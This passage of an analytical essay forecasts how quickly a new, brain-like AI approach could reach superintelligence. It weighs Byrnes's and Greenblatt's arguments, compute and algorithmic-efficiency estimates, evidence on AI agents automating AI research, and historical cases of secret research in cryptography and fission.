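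AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides a similar climb into stages. It begins with an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, then has one that can do the job of the best researcher, then a vastly better researcher, and finally superintelligence. For each gap, the forecasters first estimate how long humans would need on their own. Byrnes says the whole climb requires millions of person-years in their scenario, which is at least 30,000 times his own upper figure. Yet he and they both expect the change to be over quickly. He explains this with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

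rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027* both are very high, with AI systems supplying most of the effort. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be so low that a small group of people could do the remaining work, so his estimate does not depend on automated research.

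The gap also looks short partly because Byrnes starts counting only when a new approach does something impressive that LLMs cannot do. When a critic described how early versions might develop, Byrnes replied that anything no better than an LLM was outside his claim. As LLMs improve, this starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so the gap gets shorter and the obscure period before it gets longer, even if the total stays the same. This is how Byrnes can combine a gap of at most two years with a range of 5 to 25 years for the whole wait.

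### Checking the numbers

Thirty person-years of research could still take a long time if every experiment lasted for years. Byrnes expects a training run from random settings to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, on something like ten H100 chips. He also guesses that the run will need a thousandth of the computing that went into LLMs in 2022, and takes GPT-4 as his reference. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10²² operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, the run would last

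2 × 10²² / (10 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about two months. Finishing in two weeks would take about 40 chips. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $28,000 either way, so this is not a serious difficulty. He has also suggested that a single gaming card might do the job in many months. One H100 would need about 19 months, and a gaming card is slower.

The speed of learning leads to a similar answer. To fit twenty years of experience into two weeks, a system would have to learn about 500 times faster than a person. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of "100+-fold" from faster processing, parallel copies and the removal of human inefficiencies. At exactly 100-fold, the run would take about ten weeks instead of two, and two years would have room for about ten successive runs instead of fifty. The difference matters if researchers can find a version's faults only after training it fully,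 though at this price they could try many versions at once.

The estimate of a thousandth is more doubtful. Over twenty years, 2 × 10²² operations come to about 3 × 10¹³ a second, near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith found plausible for the brain. At his central figure, the run would need about thirty times as much computing. A large company could still supply that easily, but ten chips would take five years. The estimate also assumes an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's, and the first working version might be much less efficient.

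### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, centred a long reply to Byrnes on that possibility. He expects the first versions of a new approach to work badly, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and developers to run them on very large clusters. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a large cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Byrnes had asked for an obstacle, and Greenblatt's is the work of making the algorithm as efficient as the brain. He does not think a simple core makes this work quick, any more than it did for LLMs.

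Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new approach with LLMs, or to train it on human text even though the brain doesn't learn that way. In his view, if a brain-like algorithm would do better after imitating good data for 10²⁶ operations, somebody will train it that way. It would then be useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes doubts this would help. He imagines installing a module in a person's brain that made her automatically repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same context, and thinks it would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better at quite different tasks. What mattered to him was whether developers could find some way to use imitation, not whether the brain's own algorithm could use it.

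Greenblatt's point is the better guide to what companies will try. They already have the text, the clusters and the LLMs, so they have good reason to look for a useful way to combine these with a new algorithm. State-space models reached industrial scale this way, as parts of hybrids. But they were a modest change to a deep network, and nobody knows whether a more radical algorithm could be joined to an LLM so easily. Byrnes thinks the parts of the brain that could be added to an LLM are either irrelevant or already in use, and that the important part, the cortex, can't be added.

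Another reader of the post argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful innovations, because natural selection improves an organism in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If there were twenty, researchers might have an expensive or dim-witted AGI after finding a few and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an AI with only a few of the innovations might do nothing that LLMs could not, in which case the gap would not yet have begun. A third reader pointed out that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but that someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The copying comparison fits researchers who reconstruct the cortex from neuroscience, but much less so those who look for a new algorithm by trial and error, as most AI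 researchers do.

Greenblatt estimated that getting from the first useful system to transformative capability would take six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some probability of something like a decade. His position did not depend on LLMs themselves reaching superintelligence.

A slower climb to superintelligence need not make *transformative capability* arrive later. Suppose Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations would be enough for an efficient algorithm, and the first version needs a thousand times more. That is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as GPT-4's training run, and 100,000 chips could do them in six days. A company could then have a system that matched top experts long before anyone made the algorithm efficient. Running many copies might be expensive, which would limit what the system could do at first. Even so, much of Greenblatt's slow climb could come after G ends.

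### What Go suggests about the human range

Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, to estimate how much computing separates a skilled human from a strongly superhuman system. He measured its progress in standard deviations (SDs) of human skill. In a field of two million people, someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone 5 SDs above it would be slightly better than the best of them.

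AlphaGo Zero played about as well as the thousandth-best human after 15 hours of one training run, and somewhat better than the best human after 40 hours. If Go has between 100,000 and a million players, this was a gain of about 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt repeats this calculation in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, but warns that comparing two points in one run can overstate the rate of progress. The final version of the program had a bigger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two levels. He therefore settled on 2 to 4 SDs for a tenfold increase.

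He placed a skilled player 2 SDs above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, which is 3 SDs above the best human. The distance between them is 5.5 SDs. If a tenfold increase in computing adds *r* SDs, crossing it takes

10^(5.5/r)

times as much computing. Greenblatt put the answer at 30 to 300, while his own rates give a somewhat wider range, from 24 to 560.

Greenblatt does not expect AI in general to improve as fast as AlphaGo Zero did. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) on several standard examinations, and he estimates that it used 10 to 30 times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms). OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about 1 SD at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3, in both programming contests and a mathematics competition. Greenblatt estimates a gain of about 1.2 SDs for a tenfold increase in effective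 computing, with very wide error bars. Extrapolating from human brain size gives a much higher rate. People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12%, have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average, which implies a gain of 6 SDs for a brain ten times the size. Other assumptions about how to compare brains with computers reduce this to about 2 SDs.

| Evidence | SDs gained for ten times the computing | Increase needed for 5.5 SDs |
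|---|---|---|
| Brain size and IQ, upper estimate | 6 | 8 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, upper estimate | 4 | 24 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, lower estimate | 2 | 560 times |
| LLMs in examinations and contests | 1.2 | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight, which is reasonable for LLMs and for an extrapolation from 12% to tenfold. The comparison deserves more weight for a brain-like algorithm. The bottom row, by contrast, describes systems that learned mainly by imitation, and Byrnes argues that a new approach would not learn that way.

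The Go evidence therefore supports Greenblatt's side less than one might expect. If a skilled system takes 2 × 10²² operations to train, as Byrnes thinks, then 560 times as much is about half of GPT-4's training run, and 100,000 chips could do it in just over three days. Even the increase in the table's bottom row would take about seven months. But if the first skilled system already needs a run the size of Grok 4's, 24 times that amount would take more than nine years on the same chips, and the developer would have to wait for larger clusters or better algorithms. So the length of the gap depends more on how much computing the first useful version requires than on the rate of improvement in the table.

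Go is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play against itself as fast as its chips allow. AlphaGo Zero searched ahead before each move, and Redwood Research suggests that without this the gain might be closer to 1 SD. A system learning to run a company has none of these advantages.

Greenblatt added that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the range of human ability, and that methods based on imitation and human rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. Byrnes replied that those older programs correspond to LLMs, while AlphaGo and its successors correspond to the new approach. DeepMind did cover the last part of the range quickly. At the end of 2014 it published a network that predicted experts' moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. But Greenblatt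 pointed out that if the analogy holds, LLMs will automate a substantial share of human work first, and a new approach will then overtake the best people after a year or two of work with enormous computing resources. That gap is still short, but it doesn't fit Byrnes's picture of a small group with a few chips.

### Whether LLMs are a guide to efficiency

If early versions are inefficient, the gap between the first useful system and transformative capability depends on how fast researchers can improve them. One view, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that researchers soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other is that efficiency rises many times over through improvements that take thousands of person-years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the history of LLMs supports the first view, which implies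 a short gap.

He considers the switch to the transformer and the 2022 correction to the scaling recipe important, but thinks all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, account for a factor of two or three. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied together account for a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for changes they left out. The product is at most nine, an improvement of about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to things like better data, new kinds of training and engineering for particular chips. The gain from engineering is limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

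As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account can fit the total, and did not measure them separately.

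Other estimates are far higher. Anson Ho, who co-wrote a 2024 paper that put progress at about threefold a year, raised his best guess to tenfold in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the training computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

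These figures measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes isolates the learning algorithm, while Ho and MIRI count anything that reduces the computation needed for training, including better data. Ho doubts that algorithms explain his number. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. He thinks data explain much of the gain. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation, not counting the larger model's own training. Companies also tune models to the tests, which inflates any estimate that relies on test scores.

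Byrnes's own figure is probably too low, though. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with scale. The advantage is a factor of 7 for training runs of 10²² operations in one study, and 20 for runs of 10²⁰ in the other. Using these instead of Byrnes's factor of three would raise his total from 9 to between 21 and 60. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and thought one of them, a new optimizer, added a factor of two on its own. Byrnes had already raised his estimate once in response to comments, and he says he has never trained an LLM.

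Suppose Greenblatt is right that the first useful version of a new approach would be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. The time needed to close that gap through better software alone would then vary widely depending on which rate of LLM software progress we use.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes, core learning algorithm since 2018 | 26 |
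| 3 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 6.3 |
| 10 times | Ho's 2026 best guess | 3 |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation | 2.3 |

Slow algorithmic progress therefore helps Byrnes's case only if the new approach is efficient almost from the start. If it isn't, his own rate for LLMs gives by far the longest time in the table, unless more computing power makes up the difference. He avoids this by assuming that researchers will find the easy efficiency gains before the approach does anything impressive. Researchers do tend to speed up their experiments when they can. But a small group with toy models has little reason to solve problems that appear only at large scale, and Ho's essay quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones.

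The high rates would not carry over to a new approach either. A system that did not learn from human text would gain little from better text, and the first of its kind would have no larger model to learn from, so much of the progress that Ho and MIRI measured would not apply. A large part of the rest came from scaling up. Forethought, citing Gundlach and colleagues, reports that language models became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but that the gain would have been only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from replacing older networks with transformers, a change of design, so a group that only refined one algorithm on a fixed set of chips would have seen very little progress in those eight years.

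Byrnes also points out that the approach he expects would need so little computing that researchers could test changes quickly, which might speed up any improvements left to make. Forethought adds that if each scale of computing makes different improvements possible, past rates of progress are weak evidence about a scale nobody has reached. LLMs are therefore a poor guide to the yearly rate for a new approach. But the transformer shows that a learning algorithm can become vastly more capable with little change. If a new approach needs only more computing, and companies already own it, the gap could be short even without many new ideas.

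### What would favour each side

The size of the first impressive system would be the most informative evidence. If a small team trained a system on a few dozen chips and it did broad intellectual work that LLMs could not do, Greenblatt's main reason for expecting slow progress would no longer apply. If the first such system needed one of the world's largest clusters, Byrnes's estimate of the computing power required would be too low by a factor of thousands, and the developer could not simply buy the next hundredfold increase.

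How the system learned new work would also help show whether Byrnes or Greenblatt was right. Byrnes predicts that it could learn an unfamiliar trade with no special training data, and that any version able to do this would surpass the best humans soon afterwards. Greenblatt's view suggests that it would spend a year or more being useful but uneven, better than experts at some tasks and worse than an average employee at others. During that time, developers would probably be training it on human text or using it together with an LLM. If the system stayed this uneven for two years, Byrnes would have been wrong to expect a short gap, even if he had been right that LLMs were a dead end.

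All of this evidence would arrive after the gap had opened, and if Byrnes is right, there would be very little time to use it. Weaker evidence could come earlier if researchers working on alternatives to LLMs measured each year how much computing their methods need for a fixed task. A long series of large gains from many separate discoveries would suggest that a more powerful algorithm will also take years to refine. If a method instead came close to its best performance within months of first working, and later work added little, that would support Byrnes's view, though he would still need to show that the method could go on to learn everything else.

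## What changes when AI systems do the research

The estimates of D, B and G so far come mostly from a time when people did nearly all AI research. Researchers at the leading companies now hand a growing share of it to agents, which are LLMs that work through a task in many steps, writing and running code as needed. Even if LLMs never become transformative, they could help people find and build whatever does.

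### Why the gain differs by stage

Suppose AI does half of a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A ten-month project then takes five and a half months, so the whole goes only 1.8 times faster. The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can take over only half the work in each stage (*p* = 1/2), even an infinitely fast assistant could at most double the speed. The share of each stage that AI can take over therefore matters most.

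AI systems can probably take over a lot of the build-out. Much of that work is finding faults, adapting tools and keeping large training runs running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, the company's LLM, traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where other teams help them with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding its sessions.

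Agents are also good at making code run faster. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Its best model in May 2025 averaged a threefold speed-up, and another model in April 2026 averaged 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a gain in real training speed. But the first programs for a new algorithm would leave a lot of room too. An agent that could fit a new algorithm to a GPU as well as Gu and Dao fitted Mamba would reduce the disadvantage that Hooker described for unusual ideas.

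AI agents can speed up some of the work of closing the capability gap by running more experiments and writing better code, but they would do little to speed up learning that depends on slow events in the outside world. In discovery, an LLM can produce hundreds of proposals in an afternoon, but choosing one that deserves years of work takes much longer.

The table applies the formula to round numbers, with D set to nine years (from the Lindy estimate), B to three and G to two. The shares are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured them.

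| Stage | Years without AI help | Share of work that AI does ten times faster | Speed-up | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (D) | 9 | 20% | 1.2 times | 7.4 |
| Build-out (B) | 3 | 60% | 2.2 times | 1.4 |
| Capability gap (G) | 2 | 50% | 1.8 times | 1.1 |

The total falls from 14 years to just under ten, and discovery accounts for three-quarters of what remains. If AI could also do half of the searching, D would drop to about five years. How much a forecaster expects AI to speed up the research therefore depends mainly on the share of searching it can do, which is the hardest of the three shares to estimate. All three shares will also change over a long window, because the agents keep improving.

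### What the companies report

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where the AI would also have to identify the problem and decide what to do about it.

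Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it sorted into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. So Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings for an assessment of its own role. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, Anthropic would move about 1.35 times as fast as it would if people did that part. And some of the tasks may exist only because Claude is there to do them. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years and that nobody would otherwise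 have started it.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff had worked.

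However, an agent-workday is eight hours of a program running, which may achieve much more or much less than a person does in a day. OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim about the intern, because "under human direction" allows for any amount of help, but it makes the claim modest. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

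Estimates of the overall gain vary widely. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. People are poor judges of this gain, and an earlier METR trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

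### What outside researchers have tested

In July 2026, METR measured how far AI agents could get on a small but real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a model of about GPT-2's quality in the shortest time. By March they had cut the time to 86 seconds. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. It then let agents work on the March version and looked for the budget at which a person would have made as much progress for the same money.

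The answer was between zero and $3,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, had found only statistical noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then stopped finding more. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. If agents can reach only certain kinds of improvement, they pick those quickly and cheaply, and more spending then brings little. People are slower at first but can reach the higher branches. METR estimated human costs only roughly and did not test people and agents working together, which is how most companies use agents. Still, a new learning algorithm is much harder to find than the improvements agents made here, so a good score on those is weak evidence that agents can find one.

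Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing the search for ideas. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

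The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

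Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and had their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, expect AI to change the world slowly. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software reproduced nearly all the same failures, and the reviewers had spent months on the questions, so they knew what a good answer would involve. Newer models may do better. The failures matter for D because finding a new approach requires someone to notice that a line of work isn't working and start again.

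### Whether AI could find the new approach

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search for a new approach only as other tools do, such as PyTorch and Google. He is responding to people who expect LLM agents to discover the next approach themselves, which would make it one more step in a continuous process of AI improving AI. He isn't sure he would care if they were right, because his subject is what happens after the change to a new approach, but it matters a great deal for estimating when that change will happen.

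Comparing AI systems to PyTorch already understates their help with engineering, since they can trace a crash to its cause and PyTorch can't. The comparison is more accurate for choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this skill using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 moments when the person had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The trend is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but the test covers decisions about the next hour of work rather than the next ten years.

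Anthropic gives two reasons for expecting automation to go far. The first is that AI advances mostly by small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. That is true, but automating those steps helps little with discovery. Anthropic counts the transformer among the exceptions and says that such ideas arrive years apart. Agents that speed up the small steps in between improve *prosaic* AI, but the next big idea may take as long to arrive as before. The second reason is that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it learned to explain jokes. If so, D could shrink a lot. Anthropic admits that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement, and that if they can't, further progress might need a replacement for the transformer.

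This creates a problem for the hopeful view, because D matters only if LLMs fall short of transformative capability. An LLM that could invent a new learning algorithm largely by itself could probably invent many other things, and might already count as transformative. So in most futures where AI systems can find a new approach unaided, the world no longer needs one to be transformed. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is also weaker evidence about non-prosaic AI than it might seem, because a company could automate the making of better LLMs without developing a different kind of AI.

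AI could still shorten D drastically, most plausibly by stumbling on a breakthrough while optimizing algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimize algorithms, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI might become superhuman in the narrow capabilities while remaining mediocre in the broad ones. They doubt such a system would be much good at major breakthroughs, but suggest it might find one by accident while trying to raise a benchmark score. Their example is an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning after release, which is roughly what LLM skeptics say is missing.

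### What mathematics and science results show

AI systems have improved especially fast in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reasoning training because their answers can be checked. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

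A computer can also check a learning algorithm, at least in principle, by running it and measuring how well it learns. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already works this way. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It has improved on known solutions to some mathematical and computing problems. Small tests can also find learning algorithms that work in larger models. Muon, a variant of gradient descent, was first developed for the NanoGPT speedrun and is now widely used to train much larger models.

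But the check is far less reliable than it is for a proof. Small tests can mislead, and METR points out that the value of a change to a leading model's training may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on it. Someone trying to prove a mathematical conjecture also knows exactly what they have to prove, whereas nobody knows what a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm should be good at. If it would be good at nothing, scores can't guide the search. If Byrnes is right that a full training run would cost about $28,000, a company could test a thousand complete candidates for $28 million, but it would first need to find a thousand worth testing.

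One of Anthropic's experiments is more relevant than mathematics. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: getting a strong model to perform well when a weaker one supervises its training. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is good evidence that agents can invent training methods once somebody has defined a score that measures the goal, but for a radically new approach, finding the right score may be much of the problem.

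### Scarce computing power and the feedback loop

Testing ten times as many ideas takes roughly ten times as many experiments, unless the AI is also better at choosing which ones to run. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents used them wastefully. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results were inconclusive.

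Events at OpenAI in August 2026 showed how much demand there is for computing power. New security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and the computing power given to them in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A new approach would have to compete with other uses like these. This would hardly matter if it needed only a few dozen chips, as Byrnes expects, but if Greenblatt is right about the first versions, it would need a large cluster that LLM researchers also want.

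Some people expect AI research to speed itself up without limit, as better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms from 1% more research effort. Its estimated value is 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. *c* is the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from an AI that scores one point higher on that index. With these values of *r* and *c*, the loop sustains itself only if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

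Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI was still adding almost nothing to researchers' productivity. If Opus 4.8 makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for another recent model, *e* has averaged about 9% per point. If it makes them twice as productive, which is METR's upper figure, *e* has averaged about 4%. Both are well below the 15% threshold, but the effect was growing over this period, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the averages suggest. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

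A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In their model, if *e* stayed at 9%, algorithms would eventually improve a little more than twice as fast as they would with the same growth in staff and chips but no feedback. At 4%, they would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup would shorten a search from decades to months. They also describe how progress can come in spurts. When a system's cost has two parts and AI can reduce only one of them, improvement slows once that part is small, which is Amdahl's law again.

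All of this applies to refining deep learning, because the value of *r* comes from deep learning's history. Nobody has comparable figures for the search for a radically new approach. Researchers looking for one may also get less help from agents, because agents are expensive. Byrnes expects the new approach to come from people who play with toy models and publish what they find. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth use more than ten times as much. Sutskever's company could afford that, but most university groups with an unfashionable idea couldn't.

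## Secrecy among developers and what outsiders can see

A new approach may well develop inside a company, which doesn't have to tell anyone what it is working on. If the company kept the work secret, outsiders would miss its early stages, and the approach would seem to arrive more suddenly than it did.

Let W be the time that a new approach would need, if researchers worked on it openly, to get from the key idea to transformative capability. Suppose a developer keeps it secret for a hidden period of H years, and that during those years the work goes at a fraction *v* of its open pace. Then

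time that outsiders see = W − vH

total time = W + (1 − v)H

If W is six years, H is three, and secrecy doesn't slow the work at all (*v* = 1), outsiders see only three years of development. Anyone who counted six years from the time the news came out would predict completion three years too late. They might then conclude that new approaches need only three years, and use that figure in their next forecast. The work still takes six years, so concealment alone does not bring the completion date closer.

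Secrecy can also slow development. If the hidden work goes at a third of the open pace, the total rises to eight years, of which outsiders see five. When hidden work is slow, it is usually because fewer people can build on the idea. AI21 Labs could build Jamba within four months of the Mamba paper because Gu and Dao had published their method. But *v* need not be low if enough people know the secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and few open projects have moved faster.

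### Secret algorithms in cryptography

Some of the clearest dates come from cryptography, because secret agencies and academics have found the same algorithms independently. In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver must share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement, because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key and only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

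James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls Ellis's scheme thoroughly impractical and credits his colleague Clifford Cocks with what was essentially the RSA algorithm in 1973. (NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* attributes that algorithm to Ellis, but Cocks wrote the classified report of November 1973.) Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced RSA in 1977. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ acknowledged only in 1997.

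The general idea stayed hidden for about six years and the practical algorithm for about four, although GCHQ kept its own work secret for 27 years. The shorter figures matter more for forecasting, since anyone could use the method once the academics had published it. GCHQ's early start also did little to bring public-key encryption into general use. The products that now protect banking and online shopping were developed from the published versions.

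Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers, stayed hidden for much longer. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. When the cipher mixes in the secret key, the key affects both messages equally and cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key, and some patterns of differences occur often enough to reveal the key.

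A team at IBM knew about this attack by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American national standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that the team chose the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, IBM kept its reasons secret because the attack would work against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the same method in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, sixteen years after IBM had it.

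The government had published every step of DES, so outsiders could study the cipher throughout those years. Some worked out several of the design rules by reverse engineering. Many others suspected that the unexplained choices hid a deliberate weakness, but those choices made the cipher stronger. A product can therefore be widely used for years without outsiders learning the idea behind it. An AI company that sells access to a model reveals less than IBM did, because customers see only the model's output.

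### The silence about fission

Nuclear physicists tried to hide the progress of a whole field. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized that the newly discovered fission of uranium might lead to a bomb. He and several colleagues asked other laboratories to hold back their results on the neutrons that fission releases, which could set off a chain reaction. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared that being beaten to a discovery might cost them funding. They published in April 1939, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

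A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. *Physical Review* printed the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024), so some results stayed out of the journals for about six years.

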